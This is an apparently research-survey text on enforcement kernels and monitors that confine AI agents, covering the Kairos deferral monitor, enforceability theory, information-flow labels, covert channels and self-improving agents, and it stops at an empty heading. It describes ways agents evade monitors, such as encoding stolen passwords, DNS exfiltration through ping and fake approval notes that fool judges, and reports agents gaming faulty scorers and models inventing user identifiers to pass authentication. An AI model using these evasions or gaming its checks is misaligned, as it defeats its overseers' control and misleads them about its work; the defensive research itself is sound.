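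The events in order form a trace, σ = e₁e₂…eₙ. An outgoing event is an effect if releasing it would make it observable outside, as a file write or a network request would be. For each effect, the monitor takes the trace so far and returns one of three decisions:

δ(σᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

The released effects form a second sequence, obs(σ), in order of release. An effect becomes irreversible when it enters this sequence. The three confinement guarantees described earlier follow almost directly from the definitions, because an effect enters obs(σ) only when the monitor releases it. They depend mainly on the assumption that obs(σ) includes every effect that leaves the system, since an effect that left through an unmonitored channel would not appear in it.

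File writes are fairly easy to hold. The virtual machine sees the project folder as two layers, with the real folder as a read-only lower layer and all changes in an upper one. The agent's programs see the two combined. The monitor releases the changes by merging the upper layer into the real folder, or refuses them by discarding the upper layer.

A network request can't be recalled once sent, so the monitor holds it at the proxy. If the request would change something at the other end, the agent gets a stand-in reply and continues. If the request fetches content, the agent needs the real reply, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

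After a deferral, the agent's actions may depend on a write that the monitor later discards or on a fake reply. The monitor therefore holds the effects that follow and resolves them together with the first one. The prototype can keep only one group open, so it must decide on the current group when another effect needs holding. The monitor can't erase a discarded write from the model's record of the task, so it sends the agent a notice that lists the effects that never happened and tells it to continue with the rest.

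### Which effects the monitor defers

The monitor works through three checks in order:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as its destination, recipient or command, came from a trusted source.
3. It then checks whether the destination may receive the data that the effect carries.

An effect that passes the second and third checks goes out immediately. If it fails either, the monitor defers it. For example, an email may contain untrusted text, since someone may have asked for a summary of a web page, but the recipient's address must come from a trusted source such as the user's request.

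For the second check, the monitor keeps a set T of values from trusted sources. It accepts a steering value only if the value matches a member of T, ignoring spaces and capitalization. Nothing the agent sends can add to T. For the third check, the monitor searches each outgoing effect for members of a set S, which contains pieces of the sensitive data the agent has read.

If the policy does not mention an address, the kernel defers the action rather than refusing it. To enforce the coding agent's ban on sending data anywhere but the registry, the developer would need to add an explicit rule that refuses every other address.

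A "decision oracle" decides whether to allow the deferred effects. It can be a person, but in the tests it was a separate language model without tools. It received the user's task, the policy, the trace, the deferred effects and the origin of each value. The researchers described origins in words because a model tends to treat the label "untrusted" as a verdict. For example, a description might state that a value came from a certain file and not from the user. If the model's reply is unreadable or the call fails, the monitor refuses the effect.

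The oracle has to read untrusted text, which an attacker can use to try to manipulate its decisions. *Kairos* therefore lets the oracle release only effects that the policy has deferred, and never lets it overturn a refusal. The three guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the oracle, because they cover the route and timing of effects and do not depend on the oracle making the right decision. The oracle is therefore outside the trusted computing base for confinement.

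A language model is part of the trusted computing base for any rule that depends on its judgment, such as "send nothing that the user did not ask for". A developer who wants a rule to hold without relying on a language model has to state the rule as an explicit refusal.

### Test results

The researchers tested the system on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent cannot know all the necessary steps at the start. AutoDojo uses a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds in response to the defense. The researchers ran three agent models on AgentDojo and one older model on each of the other two benchmarks.

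| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 1.3% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 2.4% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
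| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The defense barely reduced task completion when there was no attack. GPT-4.1 completed slightly more tasks with it, but this is probably noise because each configuration ran only once. On AgentDojo, the data-flow defense CaMeL stopped more attacks, letting through 0.2% with GPT-4.1, but it completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. Someone guarding a secret that must never leak might still prefer CaMeL.

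Most of the protection came from the policy, and the oracle mainly restored the agent's usefulness. In a strict setting, the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred to the oracle. Attack success did not measurably change, but GPT-4.1 completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the oracle. In attack-free runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest.

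Holding effects reduced task completion more in long tasks. On AgentDyn, the defended agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended one. Tasks that continued after one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, while those that continued after two or more succeeded at 62%. The AutoDojo attacks that succeeded tended to involve tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle then treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. The AutoDojo attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who also studied the oracle might do better.

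The three benchmarks test authorization but not confinement, because their tools are simulated and the actions never cross a virtual machine's boundary. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event with the tool's name and labelled arguments. The real boundary would provide only file operations and requests, which would make the decisions harder. The benchmarks also contain no attacks like the pre-commit hook, in which each step is legitimate on its own, although such attacks are the main reason for deferring decisions.

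The team found that the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

### An agent that disguises data

*Kairos* excludes escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, attacks that only stop the system from working, and harm from the text of the agent's answer. Its authorization also depends on the agent not deliberately transforming data to hide where the data came from, although the agent may follow an attacker's instructions completely.

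The monitor needs this assumption because it traces data by matching text. It can observe what enters and leaves the virtual machine, but not what the model does in between. Suppose a project file contains a customer's password, which the policy marks as sensitive. The monitor finds the password if the agent puts it into a web request unchanged, but not if the agent first reverses the letters or encodes them as numbers. The request then looks like public data, and the monitor will release it without consulting the oracle if the destination comes from a trusted source.

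Failed matches are less dangerous in the check on steering values, because a monitor that does not recognize a trusted address defers the effect, which causes a delay but no leak. If the monitor does not recognize sensitive data, it can release that data. A more cautious monitor could assume that everything the agent sends might contain everything it has read. That would be sound, but *Kairos* estimates that it would defer nearly every effect after the agent first encounters untrusted material.

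Only confinement holds against an agent that disguises data. A disguised password cannot leave until the monitor releases it, but the monitor has no reliable basis for blocking it.

Rules about destinations and paths are less vulnerable to this trick. An agent can disguise the contents of a request, but it has to give the proxy a real address for the request to arrive. The coding agent's four rules are all of this kind. The malicious script cannot upload the project file to the attacker's server, however it encodes the file, and it cannot encode the key file because it never receives that file. The script could still hide project data in the names of the packages it requests from the registry, since the policy permits those requests.

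## Which policies can a kernel enforce, and which can it not?

An enforcement kernel can reliably enforce a rule if every violation happens at a definite step of a single run and the kernel can detect that step from the operations it handles. The coding agent's four rules about folders and addresses meet both conditions. A rule that something must eventually happen fails the first condition, as does full secrecy. Rules about what is sensitive, harmful or intended fail the second, although users often care about them most.

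### Violations that show in a single run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of a monitor that follows a program step by step and can intervene only by halting it. Such a monitor has a record only of what the program has done so far, with no information about what it will do next or would have done with different inputs. Reference monitors, firewalls and security kernels belong to this class, but a compiler does not, because it can analyze the whole program before the program runs.

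Schneider represents a run as a sequence of steps σ and writes σ[..i] for its first i steps. A policy P is a test on Π, the set of all runs that the program can produce. The monitor can enforce P only if there is a test P̂ on individual runs that meets three conditions:

1. P(Π) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Π: P̂(σ). The program satisfies the policy if each of its runs passes the test on its own.
2. ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P̂(τσ). If a finite run τ fails the test, every continuation of it fails too, so later good behavior cannot repair a violation.
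3. ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P̂(σ[..i]). If a run fails the test, it has already failed after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. The term is much narrower than "AI safety" and means only that some specified bad event never happens. Schneider proved that if a policy is not a safety property, no monitor of this class can enforce exactly that policy.

Suppose the developer relaxes the ban on the key file, so that the agent may read the file but may never send anything afterward. Schneider uses almost the same rule as an example. The kernel has to record only whether the agent has read the file. It allows everything before the read and everything except sending afterward. The first send after the read would violate the rule, and the kernel can refuse it before it takes effect. Schneider's monitor would halt the program at that point, while most kernels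 return an error and let the agent continue, but this difference does not change which policies a monitor can enforce.

A two-state rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup carried stolen keys to the attacker. A kernel could have enforced a two-state rule here, but ping had been left off the list of operations to check.

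A kernel cannot enforce the rule "eventually report the result to the user." An agent breaks it by never reporting, but after any finite number of steps it might still report in the next one. No finite part of the run is a violation, so the third condition fails. A deadline of 100 steps would turn the rule into a safety property. The kernel could then enforce it by halting the agent before step 101, which satisfies the rule even if the agent never reports. With a deadline of one hour, halting the agent would not work, because the hour would still run out without a report. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that some safety properties are also unenforceable.

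Schneider's result implies that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any looser one. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property. A claim that a kernel enforces a policy therefore means little without a measure of how much permitted work the kernel lets through.

### Monitors that can hold, drop and add actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) makes that second demand explicit. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything the monitor lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. The paper also gives the monitor more options than halting the program.

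| What the monitor can do | A rule that it can enforce |
|---|---|
| Halt the program | Never send after reading a certain file |
| Halt, or drop single actions | Users must log in with authentication. The monitor drops an unauthenticated login and waits for a proper one. |
| Halt, or insert actions | Cable-car passengers must show a ticket. If a passenger boards first, the monitor inserts the missing step. |
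| Halt, drop and insert (an edit automaton) | Anyone who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor holds back one half of the sale until the other half arrives. |

The extra options help only if the monitor may delay or rearrange actions. If monitors must pass on each valid action before considering the next, and the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds enforce exactly the safety properties. Once a monitor has altered a run that looked bad at the start, it can't pass on the original unchanged if that run later turns out to be valid.

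An edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can check, if it can delay actions. It holds every action until the sequence so far satisfies the policy, then releases all the held actions. If the sequence never becomes valid again, the automaton releases nothing more. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) later extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, edit automata can still enforce every reasonable safety property and some others, roughly those in which a valid run keeps returning to a state that satisfies the policy.

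An agent's actions often cannot be delayed. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied gates that must decide on each tool call before it takes effect and cannot take it back. Ray proved that such gates can enforce only safety properties, and only those that the gate's own memory and rule language can represent. For example, they cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must either release a payment that may never be confirmed or block one that would have been. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not expand the set of properties it can enforce.

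*Kairos* defers decisions, which brings it close to an edit automaton for file writes, but it can't hold a request when the agent needs the real reply. For the reporting rule, a kernel could keep all of the agent's edits out of the real project until the agent has reported on them, so the user would never find unexplained changes. But the kernel could not make the agent report, and it could not insert the report itself. A monitor cannot insert an action if it has no way to produce the contents, which Ligatti and colleagues list among the practical limits of their model.

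### Secrecy depends on runs that did not happen

Suppose a project file records whether the company is about to be sold. An agent that has read the file downloads package A if a sale is coming and package B if not. Both packages are harmless and the policy permits both. Anyone who observes the download and knows how the agent behaves learns the secret, but neither run contains a forbidden step.

Whether a run is part of a leak depends on which other runs are possible. There are four conceivable runs: "yes with A", "yes with B", "no with A" and "no with B". If all four can happen, seeing package A does not reveal whether the answer is yes or no. If only "yes with A" and "no with B" can happen, seeing package A reveals that the answer is yes. A monitor could therefore create the leak by blocking "yes with B" and "no with A".

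Schneider's first condition therefore rules out secrecy, which no test on individual runs can express. Clarkson and Schneider named such policies hyperproperties in their 2009 paper of that title. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can specify which combinations of runs a system may have. A kernel that receives one run at a time cannot check those combinations.

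As Schneider points out, a kernel can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. Practical monitors do this. One such rule is "never send after reading the file", which prevents the leak through package names but also blocks every later download, even those unrelated to the sale.

### Labels, and why they grow

Information flow control is one of the stricter rules, but a more flexible one. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps it attached as programs use the data, and checks it before the data leaves. The labels need an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive, and a join, written ⊔, which combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both originals. Bhattarai and Vu, for example, use the order untrusted ⊑ internal ⊑ confidential.

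A label can also list who may read the data. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents that tracks information flow, users A, B and C may read one piece of data and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read anything that draws on both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The lists of readers shrink as data combines. If the labels list sources instead of readers, they combine by union and grow.

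In an ordinary program, the system can often track which variables went into a result. A language model mixes everything in its input, and nobody has a dependable way to tell which parts influenced a given sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did:

label(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of everything the model received. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this rule to every message and tool description in the input. The rule closes the gap that text matching leaves in *Kairos*. An agent cannot shed the label by disguising the data, because the label attaches to whatever the model writes next.

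The drawback of label rules becomes clear within a few steps. Suppose the coding agent's developer adds two: nothing derived from project files may leave the computer, and nothing derived from web pages may determine which shell command the agent runs.

| What the model has read so far | Sources on its next output | What the kernel must now refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task | user | Nothing |
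| One project file | user, project | Every package download |
| One page of documentation from the web | user, project, web | Every package download and every shell command |

The package name may have come from the user's request, but the kernel cannot verify this, so it blocks the download. From then on the agent can do very little, although it has done nothing wrong. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that it can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe rules for relaxing labels.

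Dividing the work among several agents slows the growth, since each agent then reads only part of the data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by simulating tasks of up to 20 tool calls, spread over 5 to 20 agents. Some calls returned sensitive data, and any agent that received it, even just to pass it on, kept the high label for the rest of the task. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that ran with the high label or introduced it.

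Direct links between agents helped because no agent in the middle picked up a label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout, and a ring raised it by about 3. Adding agents lowered the share, but in the best-connected layouts the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped.

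Labels still spread under the ideal layout because some steps actually depend on sensitive results. The simulation did not include a language model, and a policy would not necessarily block a call made under a high label, so the figures do not predict how much work a real system would lose. The conclusion that layout alone cannot solve the problem is firmer because it follows from a rule that labels can only rise.

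The established remedy is a controlled exception. Declassification allows specified sensitive data to be released, and endorsement allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a stated purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that digital signatures could help decide when to endorse data. If a library's maintainers sign its documentation, for example, the system might let that documentation influence more of the agent's actions. But a signature proves only where a text came from, and a signed document can still be wrong or harmful. Any component that grants exceptions also becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a bad exception breaks the policy.

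Other researchers try to make the labels more accurate. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method that identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. The new response is about as useful and may carry a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes measuring influence by removing or altering inputs and observing how the model's actions change, or by tracing influence inside the model. It treats both as open research. In any case, relying on an estimate of influence would weaken the guarantee that the union rule provides by not needing one.

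### Lampson's confinement problem

Labels cover only the channels that the system labels. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer who gives data to a service program can be sure that the program, while running, cannot leak the data to the program's owner. This requirement is stronger than confinement in *Kairos*, where a program can still hide a message in effects that the monitor releases.

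Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- **Storage.** The service writes to something that another program can read, at the time or later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The service hides information in an output that it is supposed to produce, such as the customer's bill.
- **Covert channels.** The service uses something that nobody intended for communication at all, such as its effect on how fast the machine runs for others.

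Storage channels and legitimate channels already occur with agents. In the package-registry incident at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through the registry, a storage channel, because all of them could write to it. Project data hidden in the names of requested packages would use a legitimate channel.

Lampson's remedy was to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. The underlying difficulty is that programs sharing a processor, disk or network can affect each other, and an effect that one program can vary and another can notice will carry information. A designer can separate the programs, release outputs on a fixed schedule or limit how many requests the agent may make. Each measure makes the system slower or less convenient, and usually it reduces the rate of leakage without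 eliminating it.

### "Share nothing sensitive"

The rules so far have used terms that a kernel can recognize, such as a path, an address or an already assigned label, but people tend to state rules in other terms. If the rule is "share nothing sensitive", the kernel receives a file name, a destination and some bytes, and it can't determine from these whether the contents are sensitive. One company may publish its customer list on its website, while another may consider its list its most valuable secret.

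*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap and attributes it to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files the browser may write, and the browser controls which website receives which cookie. Each layer enforces rules about the things it handles. An agent turns an English request directly into commands and network traffic, with no layer in between that could enforce a rule about meaning.

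Developers therefore approximate what they mean with a rule about operations. *Tether* expresses one intention, keeping certain server data from leaving, in several policy languages. The Cedar policy permits the upload of one named report file, so it would let the report out even if the agent had pasted the server data into it. The Dogwood policy, mentioned earlier, forbids uploading copies that the agent has not rewritten, so it would let out a copy to which the agent had made a trivial change.

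A rule can also match the intention when the agent starts work but not when it acts. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies from certified vendors. While the agent is deliberating, the issuer revokes a vendor's certificate. The certificate file has not changed, so a hash check still succeeds, but the vendor is no longer certified. The kernel catches this only if the rule requires a current certificate and the kernel can keep the certificate's status from changing until the order is final.

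Ray separates policies by whether enforcing them requires a model to judge meaning, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient needs only a counter, and a ban on sending after the user revokes access needs only a stored fact. A ban on emailing personal information to strangers needs a model that can recognize personal information, and every such model makes mistakes.

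Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. The method sets each judge's threshold so that the judge should miss no more than a chosen share of violations. With the limit at 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78.0% of harmless instructions. With the limit at 5%, every judge had to block everything. This reflects the small test more than the judges, because half of 35 violations is too few for the method to certify a 5% limit for any judge. The judges also saw the instructions without the context they would have in real use.

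A test with a working agent found a similar trade-off. Over 949 episodes, a small model used as a gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Judges can also be manipulated. Adding a short note that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Larger models may well do better on all of these measures, but a policy that depends on them still has an error rate, unlike the transfer limit.

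### The confused deputy

A rule can match the developer's words and still fail to enforce what the developer intended. This can happen through a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own permissions for someone who should not have them. OpenAI's package registry was a confused deputy because it made outbound requests for agents that were not allowed to make their own.

An agent can be the deputy too, since it acts with the user's permissions and follows instructions in whatever it reads. Suppose a comment in a project file tells the coding agent to add a certain package, and the package contains a backdoor. The agent is allowed to read the file, download from the registry and edit the project, so the kernel correctly permits all three steps, and the developer ends up with a compromised program. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general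 pattern, in which planted text steers an agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary tool calls.

An action alone does not show whether it was authorized. Ray demonstrated this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and the same instruction behind it, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A check that sees only the action can do no better than chance (50%). Among judges that were also given the source of the instruction, one with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1% at picking out the unauthorized call, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%.

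A kernel can use the same information without a judge if it has a reliable record of where each instruction or value came from. The check on steering values in *Kairos* does this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* requires an intact record of origin for any rule that depends on history. The record helps less in cases like the successful AutoDojo attacks, where the user had told the agent to follow the document that contained the attack.

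Models can try to get around a policy even when no attacker is involved. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports tests in which models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and looked for another unsafe route after the monitor blocked a direct one. Each new request can satisfy the rule as written. The survey distinguishes the safety of single actions, which most systems check, from the safety of the whole task, and finds no current system that reliably connects the two at scale.

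### Translating intentions into policy

Someone has to turn "don't share anything sensitive" into rules the kernel can apply. The developer of a phone app can do this once, because the app has a fixed purpose. An agent gets a new task with each request, and the task changes as the work proceeds, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the policy must change with it. Writing each policy by hand would take much of the time the agent saves.

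The usual shortcut is to have a language model write the policy from the user's request and a deterministic kernel enforce it. One advantage over letting a model approve each action is that a person can read and test the policy before the agent starts. An attacker also has less opportunity to influence the policy if the model writes it before the agent reads any untrusted text. But existing systems typically don't validate the model's policy, and faulty translations from request to policy caused most of the errors in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

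*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the standard for correctly translating an English policy N into a formal policy P. N and P must lead to the same decision, allow or refuse, in every situation that the deployed system can reach. Where they differ, the kernel either allows something that N forbids or blocks legitimate work.

Nobody can check this standard mechanically, because N has no single exact meaning. Any automatic procedure that compares N with P must first interpret N, and the interpretation can be wrong in the same way as the translation. Three narrower problems remain open:

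- **Grounding.** The words in N need definitions that fit the particular system, such as which files count as sensitive and which sites count as trusted. Users rarely supply them.
- **Checking.** Restricting the English to fixed patterns, or the policy to a simple language, might make the comparison reliable enough to be worth something.
- **Synthesis.** A translator should come with a limit on how far P can depart from N, and should be able to revise P as the task develops.

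A simple policy language also makes it easier to check whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Ray proved that no program can always determine this for a sufficiently expressive language, because the rules can encode an arbitrary computation, and the program would then have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time, for a restricted language in which counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit. That language still covers spending limits, quotas and bans on sending after the user revokes access.

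Such analysis can reveal that a rule never applies or that two rules conflict. Schneider recommended deriving consequences from the formal rules, or running them on sample scenarios, and looking for results that contradict the informal requirement. This finds many mistakes, but only those that someone thinks to look for. Verifying the policy engine doesn't find the rest, because the proof shows only that the engine applies the formal policy correctly. If the translator has taken "sensitive" to mean files in a folder named "private", the engine will protect that folder but release passwords stored outside it.

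## How can the kernel stay fixed when the agent changes and the kernel needs repair?

An enforcement kernel can stay fixed while an agent rewrites itself if the agent can edit only files outside the kernel. Repairs then need a route that the agent cannot use, such as updates that the operator signs. Tests of two systems from 2026 suggest that keeping the kernel fixed is manageable, although neither test was very demanding. Allowing repairs safely is harder, because anything that lets an operator repair the kernel could also let an attacker change it.

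### What a self-improving agent may edit

Many self-improving agents leave the model's weights alone and edit the program around the model, such as its prompts, tools and notes. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses a notation that covers both kinds of change. The system after k rounds is

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

where Θ is the model, H the harness, Φ the procedure that makes improvements and D the stored experience. Each round applies the procedure to the system, including to itself:

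(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

The formula leaves out the independent evaluator, a set of tasks and a scoring rule that Φ cannot read, train on or modify.

Even designs that aim to make everything editable keep something like a kernel fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the agent that does the tasks and the agent that rewrites agents into one Python program, which can edit any of its own code. Their main experiments still fixed the underlying model, the evaluation and the rule for selecting which version to build on next. They write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change the evaluation and the selection rule too.

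The evaluator is usually kept outside the code an agent can edit because the agent could otherwise raise its score without getting better. *L3M* (2026), a harness whose source code agents may work on, gives the examples of an agent changing the evaluator or, if the test is a formal proof, weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. The "no internal hard invariants" result applies here too, since an agent can remove a scoring rule inside the editable program just as it can remove a safety rule.

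### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built on this split. Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran it on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180 in model usage. The editable part, called the genome, includes anything the agent could have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade.

| Genome (editable) | Kernel (the agent cannot write to it) |
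|---|---|
| Prompts for the agents that do the work and for the "meta agent" that proposes edits | Scoring programs and hidden test data |
| The meta agent's own procedure | The gate that accepts or rejects edits |
| Tools, with their tests | The archive of earlier versions |
| Skills, and a "playbook" of lessons with the evidence for each | Spending limits and the record of rewards |

This kernel also scores work and manages long jobs, which an enforcement kernel doesn't need to do, but it is isolated in much the same way. Agents work in fresh sandboxes that contain the genome and the public part of the task, normally without a network connection. The kernel's code, the hidden data and the passwords stay outside these sandboxes. The kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's account of them, and it scores each solution in a separate sandbox.

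When the meta agent proposes an edit, it also predicts what the edit will improve. The gate then applies these tests:

1. The edit may change at most 12 files, all in the genome. Every kernel file must be identical to the byte.
2. The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks. One set has three tasks, such as writing a parser for a common spreadsheet format. The other, which the gate holds out as a check, has two.
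3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

Only one edit that the system wrote for itself went through these tests, and the gate rejected it. The edit added four lessons to the playbook, drawn from the notes of 16 earlier runs. One was that, before starting a search, the agent should list the approaches tried in earlier notes. With the lessons, the score on the first set rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000. But the agent also ran more experiments, and the cost rose by a factor of 2.02, from $2.72 to $5.50.

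Ganesan considers the gain within noise because each task ran only once, and thinks a person should decide whether such a gain is worth double the cost. Every discovery in the paper came from the original genome, and several depended on changes Ganesan made by hand. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a kernel can stay fixed while the agent keeps changing, because this agent never adopted a change to itself.

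### A fixed kernel with a faulty test

The experiment says more about what happens when the kernel's own rules are wrong. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round of attempts:

- One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. An agent took a network with five parameters and rewrote four of them as constants in the program, so the scorer counted one.
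- Another task was to find a large quantum error-correcting code. The formula for partial credit gave 0.8127 to a candidate that was not a valid code, and 0.80 to the best confirmed one.
- In a search for planets, which show up as small dips in a star's brightness, the scorer accepted "dips" of 500% to 1200%. A real dip cannot exceed 100%.
- After Ganesan fixed that scorer, an agent noticed that some kinds of event had no limit on credit. It submitted 240 single events and 39 pairs.

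No agent altered the kernel in any of these cases. The kernel applied its scoring rules exactly as written, but the rules were faulty, so it needed better rules rather than stronger protection against modification. In two of the cases, the agents described the loophole in their own notes or messages, so reading those was an easy way to catch it. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for one.

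A fifth fault got past several checks meant to catch such errors. In its autonomous mode, the system chooses a problem and an agent writes the scorer. The kernel tests the scorer on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third checks the final result without access to the scorer. In one run, the problem was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The record is 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so the record scored 0.455, a worse network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364.

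All the checks passed, but they tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks, not whether it ranked better ones higher. The agents found no network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no damage. If they had found one, the system would have treated it as a regression and left it out of the report.

Careful testing can remove faults like these, but no gate can be perfect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can accept exactly the changes that are real improvements, even with a very simple score. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise, and that the current version scores 0. For any gate G that always reaches a verdict, there is a candidate C that contains its own source code and does the following:

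- It runs G on itself.
- If G accepts, C runs forever and scores 0.
- If G rejects, C outputs 1 and scores 1.

If G accepts C, the change improves nothing, and if G rejects C, the change is a real improvement. A randomized gate whose chance of error is at most one in three does no better, because it could be converted into a deterministic gate.

The theorem allows a cautious gate that never accepts a bad change but rejects some good ones. For a safety rule, rejecting a good change is usually the better mistake. The construction also depends on the candidate predicting the gate's verdict, which is harder in practice if part of the test is hidden. Ganesan likewise credits hidden data, and scorers tested on known good and bad cases, with keeping most results honest. He found that better prompts did not have this effect.

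### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Ganesan's gate tests whether an edit helps. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, built a kernel that decides whether the agent has the authority to make the edit at all. It covers other consequential actions too, so it is closer to the enforcement kernels described earlier. They work at the company ARYA Labs, which uses the kernel to control an AI system that modifies its own components. The kernel is meant to have four properties:

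1. **A separate process.** The agent's programs can use the kernel's interface but cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
2. **The only available path.** Every consequential action passes the kernel before it takes effect, and the deployment provides no other route. In the commercial systems that Dobrin and Chmiel compare with theirs, the agent's own software has to call the control, so a compromised agent could skip the call.
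3. **Fail-closed operation at two levels.** If the kernel is unreachable, or its reply is unreadable or has a bad signature, the action does not happen. If the kernel is not running, the agent will not start, and if the kernel disappears for long enough, the agent has to stop taking consequential actions. An agent that managed to disable the kernel would therefore disable itself.
4. **Externally signed records.** Every allowed action adds an entry to a log. The kernel signs the entry, and an operator's key that the kernel does not hold signs the chain of entries.

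The second property relies on four checkpoints, any of which can block a request: at the web server, in the application, at the point where a tool runs, and in the client library that sends requests. An automated check blocks any deployment that is missing a checkpoint, and a background program looks for allowed actions that bypassed them. A compromised agent could presumably reach the client library, which runs inside the program that makes the requests, so the guarantee has to depend on the other three checkpoints.

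Fail-closed operation does not help if an attacker takes over the kernel and makes it approve everything, because every checkpoint will pass the request along. With the signed log, an outside party who also has the policy, the requests and the operator's public key can recompute what the kernel should have decided and find the discrepancy. This detects the takeover only after the actions have happened, and only if someone runs the comparison.

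The kinds of request that the kernel accepts are set at compile time, so the agent cannot register a new one. But operators need to change some rules while the system runs, such as which software modules a worker process may load. These rules are in a separate Python program called the policy sidecar. The kernel filters each proposed change by the caller's role and by the length, number and complexity of the patterns in the change.

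These filters are especially important because the sidecar reads an empty list of patterns for a path as "allow everything", so an attacker could open a path by deleting its rules. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore treat an empty list as a privileged operation. Refusing by default would be safer, since the worst result of a lost rule would then be an outage.

### The self-modification trial

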